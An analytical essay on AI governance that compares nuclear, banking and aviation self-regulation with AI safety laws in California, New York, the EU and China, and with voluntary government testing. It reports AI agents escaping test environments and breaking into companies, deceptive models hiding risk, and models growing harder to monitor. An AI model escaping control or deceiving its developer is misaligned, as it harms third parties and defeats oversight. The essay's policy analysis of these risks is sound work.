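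INPO inspects each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review and a smaller visit. A full review team has traditionally had 18 to 25 experts, including people who do the same jobs at other companies' plants. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies and examine subjects that regulators find awkward, such as leadership. The NRC had long been reluctant to judge how companies manage their staff because it feared that managers would feel less responsible for safety. INPO's standards often go beyond what the law requires. Inspectors score the plant from 1 to 5 and give the results to the company's chief executive in person.

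The results stay confidential. Members may not share INPO's reports with outsiders or use them to gain an advantage over competitors. INPO argues that workers wouldn't speak frankly without confidentiality. But it also means the public can't use the scores to shame a bad plant, as it could use the toxic release data to shame a polluting factory.

The pressure to improve has to come from elsewhere. Some of it comes from other chief executives, who expect a poor performer to catch up, and some comes from insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies run collectively, receives INPO's evaluation reports, and the results affect what members pay for cover. The industry also runs its own enforcement pyramid. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort,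 INPO can suspend the company's membership.

INPO can't close a plant, however, and a suspended member would keep its licence. The NRC can close one, and a manager who ignores a private warning from INPO risks a public one from the NRC. When INPO finds something a company must report by law, it tells the company's managers so that they can report it. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO promises to make sure the NRC finds out. The NRC also receives some of INPO's operating data, and NRC employees can watch some INPO inspections if the companies agree.

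### Why power companies pay to have each other inspected

In *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on how the US nuclear industry changed after the Three Mile Island accident, Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a surprising success. He called its method "communitarian regulation". The book's title refers to the companies' motive, since an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them.

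INPO's budget averages $5 million a year per member. Suppose another serious accident anywhere in the country would cost a power company $5 billion, because the government would close its plants too. The dues are then worth paying, even for a company whose own plants are perfectly safe, if INPO reduces the yearly chance of such an accident by at least 0.1 percentage points.

INPO's achievements are hard to judge. The organization reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer since its early years, that workers' radiation doses are near record lows and that the typical plant is available to generate more than 93% of its maximum output. These are INPO's own claims, and they don't directly measure the chance of a serious accident. The companies also gained decades of experience over the same period, and the NRC says it improved its oversight after 1979.

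The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, disputed the NRC's claim. After a two-year investigation, POGO accused the NRC in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) of leaving significant safety problems unresolved for years and of giving way to the industry for almost two decades. If POGO was right, either INPO deserves more of the credit for the improvement or the plants were less safe than they looked.

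The next few years may show how much INPO depends on the regulator. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable concluded that developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026). They thought INPO could publicly support a strong regulator. If the NRC weakens, researchers could watch whether plants respond more slowly to INPO's findings. The number of emergency shutdowns would be a poor guide because it had already risen in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

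After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission heard from INPO's leaders and considered proposing a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

Like nuclear power companies, frontier AI developers are few and share a reputation, but a developer could gain from a rival's accident because the rival's customers would need another supplier. When American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most had their own territories, so they had little to gain from each other's accidents. Some now compete, and INPO says they still share safety information, which is mildly encouraging.

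Peer inspection would also be harder in AI. An engineer from one nuclear plant can inspect another without learning much that is commercially valuable. If OpenAI lent an engineer to inspect Anthropic, the engineer might come back with research ideas worth billions of dollars. An INPO for AI would probably have to hire inspectors who don't return to a rival, at least for some time. But the knowledge of inspectors who stay away from frontier development for long would become outdated.

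### Investment banks that could walk away

In the United States, no agency had the legal authority to supervise the holding company at the top of an investment bank. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, offered to supervise these companies anyway if the banks agreed. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* explains that the banks had a good reason to accept, because their European operations could avoid oversight by the European Union if the SEC supervised the whole company.

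Bear Stearns, one of the banks in the programme, nearly collapsed in March 2008, and a competitor bought it. By late September, the SEC had no independent investment banks of this kind left to supervise. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September. He said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". Because the banks could leave the programme whenever they liked, they had less reason to believe that the SEC was in charge.

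A bank's right to leave the programme limits the safety measures the SEC can ask for. Suppose the programme is worth $200 million a year to a bank because it keeps European supervisors away. The SEC can ask for measures that cost the bank up to $200 million a year. If it asks for measures that cost $300 million, the bank saves $100 million by leaving, even if the measures would prevent much greater losses to everyone else.

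| Cost to the bank of what the SEC asks for | Value of staying in the programme | What the bank does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50m | $200m | Complies |
| $200m | $200m | Doesn't care either way |
| $300m | $200m | Leaves |
| $300m, with a $500m penalty for leaving | $200m | Complies |

The supervisor also has the least power during a boom, when it needs power most. A careful bank gives up larger profits then, so the same safety measure costs it more. A supervisor who knows this may not ask for the measure. In his statement, Cox doesn't mention any bank threatening to leave, but the banks may never have needed to make that threat.

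Cox had an interest in this explanation because it put the blame on the law rather than on his agency. The SEC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, found that it had repeatedly missed warning signs at Bear Stearns, according to CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year?*. Cox replied that the inspector general's main findings came down to the lack of legal authority. This is only partly convincing, because an agency can notice warning signs even if it lacks the legal authority to act on them.

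Compulsory supervision also did poorly in 2008. The day before Cox ended the programme, federal regulators closed Washington Mutual, a savings bank they had full legal authority to supervise. So the SEC might not have saved Bear Stearns even if Congress had given it more power. A supervisor probably needs both the competence to see a problem and the power to insist on a solution, and the SEC seems to have lacked some of each.

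Government testing of AI models in the United States has the same weakness. The developers that have agreed to it can presumably withdraw. A developer that did so would lose some of its reputation, the help of government experts and perhaps the goodwill of an administration that can restrict its exports. The size of these losses limits what the government can ask for. If officials asked a developer to delay a model for six months, the developer could easily lose more by complying than by withdrawing.

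The banks also joined because they faced compulsory supervision elsewhere. State laws and the EU's AI Act may give AI developers the same incentive. If Congress overrides the state laws and relies on voluntary testing instead, developers will have one less reason to cooperate. A federal law that overrides state laws should therefore make at least some testing compulsory.

In other respects the banks' supervisors had an easier job than AI regulators have. They could measure a bank's capital, use accounting standards, and study a long history of bank failures. The banks also depended on one another, because they lent each other money, but they didn't police each other as the power companies did. A bank that worried about a rival could protect itself by pulling its money out, which made the rival's collapse more likely. Companies seem to inspect each other only when they share a danger that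 none of them can escape alone. AI developers can't escape a public backlash, but they may well hope to win the race before it comes.

### What the regulator didn't know about the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker such as Boeing needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly a new model. The FAA lets some of the maker's own employees check on its behalf whether parts of the design meet its requirements. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, and Boeing's engineers know Boeing's aircraft best. The argument for letting AI developers design their own safeguards is much the same.

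The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions of the 737, and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from this sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. The pilots lost control, and 346 people on board died.

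*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the US House Transportation Committee, describes several things that Boeing knew and the FAA didn't.

| What happened at Boeing | Why the FAA missed it |
| --- | --- |
| A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | The law didn't require Boeing to share the test, although federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds |
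| In 2016 an employee acting for the FAA worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The employee raised this inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA |
| In 2013 Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid stricter certification and more pilot training | An employee acting for the FAA agreed with the plan |
| Boeing didn't classify MCAS as critical to safety | The FAA looks harder at systems with that label |

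Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation's own inspector general agreed with the report's most important point. The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* found that the FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so, as at Three Mile Island, it was possible for everyone to follow the rules and still miss the danger.

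The House committee also documented cases, involving several Boeing designs, in which the FAA's experts considered something unsafe but their managers sided with Boeing. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much. The committee called this regulatory capture. The airlines may also have made mistakes, since investigators found problems with Lion Air's maintenance records, but a safe aircraft shouldn't depend so heavily on one sensor.

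Letting companies propose their own safeguards makes sense only if the regulator can check them. The 737 MAX illustrates how that check can become worthless even while it remains in place. The FAA decided what to examine partly based on how Boeing described its own systems. If a company can make a dangerous part sound routine, the regulator won't check it.

This could easily happen with AI. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. AI developers constantly give existing models new abilities, such as longer memory or permission to control other software. If a law requires a full safety review for a new model and a quick one for an update, a developer under pressure from its rivals, as Boeing was from Airbus, has a reason to call a new model an update.

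An AI regulator would also have fewer standards to check test results against. The FAA had a figure for how quickly pilots should respond, so anyone who saw a result of more than 10 seconds could tell it was bad. There is no agreed figure for how often an AI agent may exceed its permissions. Until there is, a regulator that delegates testing to a developer would need more expertise, because it would have to judge the developer's choice of test as well as the result.

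The FAA could ground the 737 MAX when it was already in service, but an AI regulator would lose the equivalent power over a model once its weights had spread. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, though only after China, the EU and Canada had acted, and it was still grounded 18 months later.

Changing the delegation system has been difficult too. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, but the office wasn't sure that the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious problem in the part of Boeing that does the delegated work.

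### Airlines and regulators that pooled their data

The day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut power to part of the tail. They landed safely. The captain reported some warning messages in the maintenance log but didn't mention how the crew had saved the aircraft, so the next crew didn't know.

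Aviation passes on this kind of lesson through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry set up in 1997. According to slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, CAST's members include airlines, aircraft makers, unions and several government agencies. They make decisions by consensus and carry them out voluntarily.

CAST's teams of experts began by reviewing airline accidents from 1987 onwards, looking for recurring causes and combining the best remedies into one plan, according to *Safer Skies*, an article in the magazine of the pilots' union ALPA. Other teams then worked out how to put the remedies into practice. The FAA and the airlines also collect voluntary reports from employees to find hazards before an accident happens.

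CAST aimed to cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 80% in ten years. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* repeats CAST's claim that its measures cut the fatality rate by 83%. NHTSA (2016), the American road safety regulator, gives the same figure for 1998 to 2008 in a document on what it could learn from aviation, but more cautiously credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

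CAST's contribution to the fall depends on how the risk would have changed without it. The table sets the original risk at 100 and assumes that other improvements would have reduced it by a fixed percentage each year.

| Yearly fall without CAST | Risk after ten years without CAST | Further cut due to CAST if the actual risk was 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 83% |
| 5% | 60 | 72% |
| 10% | 35 | 51% |
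| 16% | 17 | Almost nothing |

Other causes seem unlikely to have produced a fall of 16% a year, since airlines replace their aircraft slowly. But nobody knows how large a fall they did produce, and there was no comparable group of American airlines unaffected by CAST's work. Chance may also explain part of the improvement. Two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, the year before CAST began. If CAST's baseline includes that year, some of the improvement would probably have come anyway, because a very bad year is usually followed by a more normal one.

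CAST probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, because it matched remedies to specific causes of accidents. It also had help from a regulator that could make remedies compulsory. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* lists CAST as one of several parts of the agency's oversight, along with the airlines' own safety management systems and the agency's work on compliance.

Boeing and the FAA both belonged to CAST, but their membership didn't bring the MCAS test results to the FAA's attention. A voluntary group can only pool what its members choose to share, so it is good at finding hazards that every member wants to fix but bad at finding those that one member would rather not discuss.

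*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to recommend how groups such as the Frontier Model Forum should work. It argues that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in making frontier AI safer. Aviation and nuclear power support this, but they are two of the most successful examples. Responsible Care and the investment banks give much less reason for hope. Which examples are the better guide depends on whether AI has the conditions that helped airlines and power companies.

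### How well AI fits the successful cases

The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| | Small accidents to learn from | Mature safety standards | Companies depend on each other's safety | Public power to compel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power since 1979 | Many minor faults | Yes | Strongly | Strong |
| Investment banks, 2004 to 2008 | Many earlier losses | Yes, though they misjudged the risks | Strongly, but banks could pull out their money | Weak over the holding companies |
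| Certification of the 737 MAX | Few for the new software | Mostly, with gaps for new technology | Weakly | Strong, but partly delegated |
| CAST | Many | Yes | Fairly strongly | Strong |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Some, of uncertain relevance | Few | Partly | Limited |

There are more small AI accidents to learn from than there were a year ago, after the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. A group like CAST could look for common causes. But the lessons may not last as long as they do in aviation. An airline can fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a remedy keeps saving lives. A developer may replace its best model within months, and the new model may fail in different ways.

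It is also unclear whether small AI accidents resemble the large ones that people fear. At Three Mile Island, minor faults combined into a major accident, so fixing minor faults probably made major accidents less likely. An AI model that broke into a company during a test may have done so for reasons that would also matter in a catastrophe, such as ignoring the limits of its task. But a model that was trying to deceive its developer might cause no small accidents until it could cause a large one, so people relying on incident data would become more confident as a large accident became possible.

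Standards can develop faster than incident records. INPO started inspecting plants before it had decades of data, and it has kept revising its standards as it learned. AI developers could do the same, starting with subjects where other industries have experience, such as computer security and running tests safely. They would have much less to copy for judging whether a model is trustworthy.

The Three Mile Island accident frightened the power companies into creating INPO that same year. AI companies can also move quickly: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and six technology companies signed the White House Accord less than three months later. But the Accord doesn't give the companies shared inspectors or a common scale for rating each other, and no insurer has to read the auditors' findings.

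## How do the laws in force split the work?

California and New York require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The European Union gets a similar result through a voluntary code, and has much stronger powers over developers that fall short. China checks chatbots for forbidden content before public release but leaves most catastrophic risk to companies' own pledges.

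### California: follow your own plan

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Their safety frameworks must cover ten subjects, according to AGORA's copy of the act. These include how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of using the model internally. The act doesn't prescribe how to handle any of these subjects, and no official has to approve the framework.

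The developer can also change the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days along with a justification, which doesn't have to satisfy anyone. A developer therefore breaks the law if it ignores a promise in its framework, but not if it deletes the promise first. On this reading, SB 53 left Anthropic free in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, provided it published the change and its reasons on time.

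When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

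Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But few events count as critical safety incidents. A developer doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or the loss of control over a model, until it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. The one important exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, which the developer must report even if it has caused no harm.

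This definition had been in force for about seven months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 didn't cover the attack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

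Employees can report some of what a developer does not disclose. SB 53 protects those who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

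These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who sees something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. This leaves a gap, because much of what SB 53 leaves to the developer's judgement is dangerous without being illegal. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

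Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of the framework or the reporting rules. The penalty can't exceed $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the act sets no penalty if they don't. The act doesn't give any official the power to halt a model.

### New York: a regulator that can add to the rules

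New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and then negotiated amendments, which she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Much of the amended text matches California's SB 53 word for word, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so New York's law has the same gap on stolen weights and escaped agents.

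The deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter, at 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion.

The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and large developers pay for it. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and a contact for the office. This requirement is closer to a registration than a licence, because the act doesn't make the filing depend on whether the model is safe. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of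 any company the duty applies to.

The office's power to write rules is probably the most important difference from California. It can consider further reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. If another agent broke into a company in March 2027 without hurting anyone, New York's office could write a rule about reporting such break-ins, while California's legislature would need to pass a new law. The office still couldn't tell a developer which safeguards to use or what level of risk to accept.

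Penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. New York's act is weaker than California's in that it has no section protecting whistleblowers.

### The European Union: sign the code or prove your own method

The EU's rules cover more models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can try to convince the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, that its model is an exception, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Unless the Commission agrees, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

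These duties are vague. Article 55, for example, requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without defining the word. The Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up, turns the duties into specific practices. A developer that signs and follows the Code's safety chapter can use it to show that it complies with Article 55. One that doesn't must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Developers may rely on the Code only until a formal European standard replaces it.

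The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed reported that Meta refused to sign any of it, calling the Code too restrictive and saying it set Europe "down the wrong path". No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

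Meta therefore has to design its own way of complying with Article 55 and defend it. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That seems overstated, since Meta is still free not to sign, but the Code is clearly less voluntary than the White House Accord, which a company can decline without having to explain itself to anyone.

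Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, and a developer that ignores the request can face a fine.

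The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. This addresses a weakness of voluntary promises, because the developer still designs the safeguard but can no longer quietly abandon it. The talks and binding commitments resemble the lower levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and a recall is near the top.

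### What the Commission has done with its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That was just before the enforcement powers began. In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. In another, the Commission asked developers about the security of their models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

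By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

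Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The agents escaped during tests, so a developer could argue that the duties didn't apply yet. But Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to do this.

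Under the narrow reading, a developer's duties would begin only when the model reached the market. Some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 occurred at an earlier stage. The argument for the exemption would be weaker for models that were already on sale when the developer tested them.

The Commission also has to be able to check what developers tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, backed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, objects that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, Uuk reports. The Commission has started preparing its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), an article in a German trade outlet.

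### China: state tests for speech, pledges for catastrophe

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop models without offering such a service. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm, and can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation.

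Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The standard lists 31 risks, mostly about political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass easily and still be good at helping someone write malicious software.

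For this kind of content, the Chinese state decides what is acceptable and the company has to meet the standard. For catastrophic risk, the state relies mostly on the voluntary commitments that 17 companies signed in 2024. But the government probably has more power than the written rules give it, because a Chinese company that officials privately warned about a dangerous model would be unlikely to question their legal authority.

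### One developer under all four regimes

Suppose a developer called Harrow has yearly revenue of $2 billion and offices in San Francisco and New York. It trains a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations, enough to cross both the American and European thresholds. Harrow plans to release the model in early 2027 and, unlike the leading American developers, also wants to offer a chatbot in China.

Harrow first writes its framework. It decides that a model needs strong safeguards against biological misuse if the model at least doubles the share of novices who can plan a difficult laboratory procedure. California and New York require Harrow to publish this threshold, but neither can order a stricter one. New York also requires Harrow to file its disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. In the EU, Harrow notifies the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk and chooses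 whether to sign the Code. China's chatbot rules don't require such a threshold.

Next, Harrow tests the model and finds that 10% of novices succeed without it and 18% succeed with it. The model multiplies their success rate by 1.8, which is below the threshold, so Harrow decides to release it with ordinary safeguards. In California and New York, Harrow has to publish a summary of the assessment and follow its own framework, and it has done both. If Harrow had written a more careful plan, with a threshold of 1.5, the same release would have violated the law.

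The Commission could ask why Harrow chose a doubling as its threshold, evaluate the model itself, and ask for more safeguards if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern. That would take time, and the model might be on sale by then. In China, Harrow would have to show that its chatbot refuses the questions it should and complete its filing. An official there could object more easily to an answer about politics than to the laboratory result.

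Before the release, an agent running on the model leaves its test environment and breaks into a German logistics company's systems, causing $3 million of damage but no injuries. Harrow doesn't think the agent deceived it, so it files no incident report in California. It files none in New York either, unless the office has added to the reporting rules by then. Either state might still learn something from Harrow's regular summary of the risks of internal use, but only if Harrow had assessed the incident as a catastrophic risk.

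In the EU, serious harm to property can count as a serious incident, so Harrow may have to report the break-in without undue delay. Its lawyers could argue that the model was still in development. The Commission could send questions anyway, and Harrow would take a considerable risk by ignoring them. China's chatbot rules wouldn't apply, because Harrow has no public service there yet.

| | What Harrow decides | What Harrow must disclose | What the authority can do |
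| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and release | Framework and risk summaries to the public; internal-use summaries and critical incidents to the state | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | The same | Much the same, plus its owners; critical incidents within 72 hours | Add reporting duties; sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | A method of compliance, which the Commission can challenge | Serious incidents, and whatever the Commission needs to check compliance | Evaluate the model; seek safeguards, restriction or recall; fine up to 3% of turnover |
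| China | Most safeguards against catastrophe | Its filing and security assessment; training data and algorithm on request | Order corrections and suspend the service |

The size of the penalties affects how seriously Harrow takes its own plan. Suppose the new model will earn $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, and Harrow is tempted to skip another round of tests that its framework requires before release. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 18 hours of the model's revenue, and New York's higher penalty equals about two days. The EU's maximum, 3% of $2 billion, is $60 million, or about six weeks of the model's revenue.

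If the tests would take two months, the delay would cost Harrow more than a fine in Europe, even if the fine were certain. This comparison omits the embarrassment a lawsuit by the Attorney General would cause Harrow in front of customers and recruits, the possibility that a single episode involves several violations, and the loss of the European market for as long as a recall lasted. The American laws depend mainly on embarrassment, while the EU can seriously damage a developer's business if the Commission is willing to.

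### Who decides what is acceptable?

In California, New York and the EU, the developer writes the plan and the state enforces it. Critics object that this lets the developer decide how much danger other people have to live with. Harrow's threshold, for example, allows multiplying a novice's chances by 1.8 but not doubling them. The people who chose it were not elected, and California residents can read the decision but can't appeal it.

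Supporters reply that any technical details legislators wrote into law would soon be wrong. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of prescriptive technical requirements, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it would have to obey such requirements, but there is some evidence for its view. OpenAI's o1 showed the weakness of SB 1047's computing threshold at about the time of the veto, and within months SB 53's own definition of an incident didn't cover the first big agent attack.

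The same episode also supports the critics. California's definition was out of date by July 2026 and still hadn't changed by December. The fault lay in letting only the legislature revise it, whereas New York's office will be able to revise the rules for reporting. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of an incident. So the fact that rules go out of date is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to leave them to the developer.

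The argument also applies better to safeguards than to limits. The best way to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon may change several times a year. The limit on how much help is acceptable should change much less often, since it depends on how bad the weapon would be and how many people might try to build one. Governments know more than developers do about how many people might try.

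A regulator that set the limit would also have to choose the test, and replace it when models or novices got better. Suppose it ordered every developer to use Harrow's threshold and apply strong safeguards to any model that doubles novices' success rate. Harrow could respond by choosing an easier task, on which 60% of novices succeed without help. No model could then cross the threshold, because even a 100% success rate would be only 1.67 times as high. China's 95% refusal rate likewise means little unless someone competent picks the questions.

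A state that wants to define acceptable risk therefore needs people who can design these tests, which is a lot to ask of an emergency services agency or a financial regulator. That difficulty also explains why legislators left defining acceptable risk to developers. California may soon take back some of that responsibility. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for new legislation that include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

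## What do developers and governments gain by cooperating without compulsion?

The laws in California, New York and the EU mostly require developers to produce documents and hand them over. They don't put government weapons experts in touch with the engineers who built a model. Developers and governments have arranged this contact by agreement, and the resulting tests have led developers to fix serious flaws, in one case within a day. But either side can hold something back when cooperation becomes inconvenient.

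### What each side brings

OpenAI's policy proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists resources the US federal government has that no company can copy: classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, the ability to coordinate with other countries, and expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Developers have the models before anyone else does and employ the people who built them and know how their safeguards work.

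Nuclear weapons are a good example because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic's engineers can't know for certain which technical questions would help someone build a bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, knows this but doesn't run Claude, Anthropic's model. Together they built a classifier that automatically sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier is in use on real conversations and seems to work well. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

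Suppose people have ten million conversations a day with a model, ten of them dangerous, and the developer uses a filter to flag those ten. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, staff get about 10,000 false alarms a day and will struggle to find the dangerous ones. If it wrongly flags 0.001%, they get about 100. The government's experts can describe a dangerous conversation, but they need the developer's traffic to find out how many students and historians the filter flags by mistake.

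Cryptography, the codes that protect computer systems, raises a similar problem. On 3 December 2026, officials met the signatories of the White House Accord and discussed whether AI companies' recent discoveries threaten it. According to CNA, the government assessed that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Although the companies made the discoveries, the government probably knows more about which systems they could endanger, and everyone else has to take its assessment on trust.

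### How testing before release works

Two government bodies do most of this testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Department of Commerce. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

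CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements let it test models before and after release, and in classified facilities when necessary. Experts from other parts of government can take part. Developers often provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, because when a model refuses to answer, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got past the refusals.

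On the same day in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two bodies, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The table compares what each company gave the testers.

| | OpenAI, to AISI | Anthropic, to CAISI and AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
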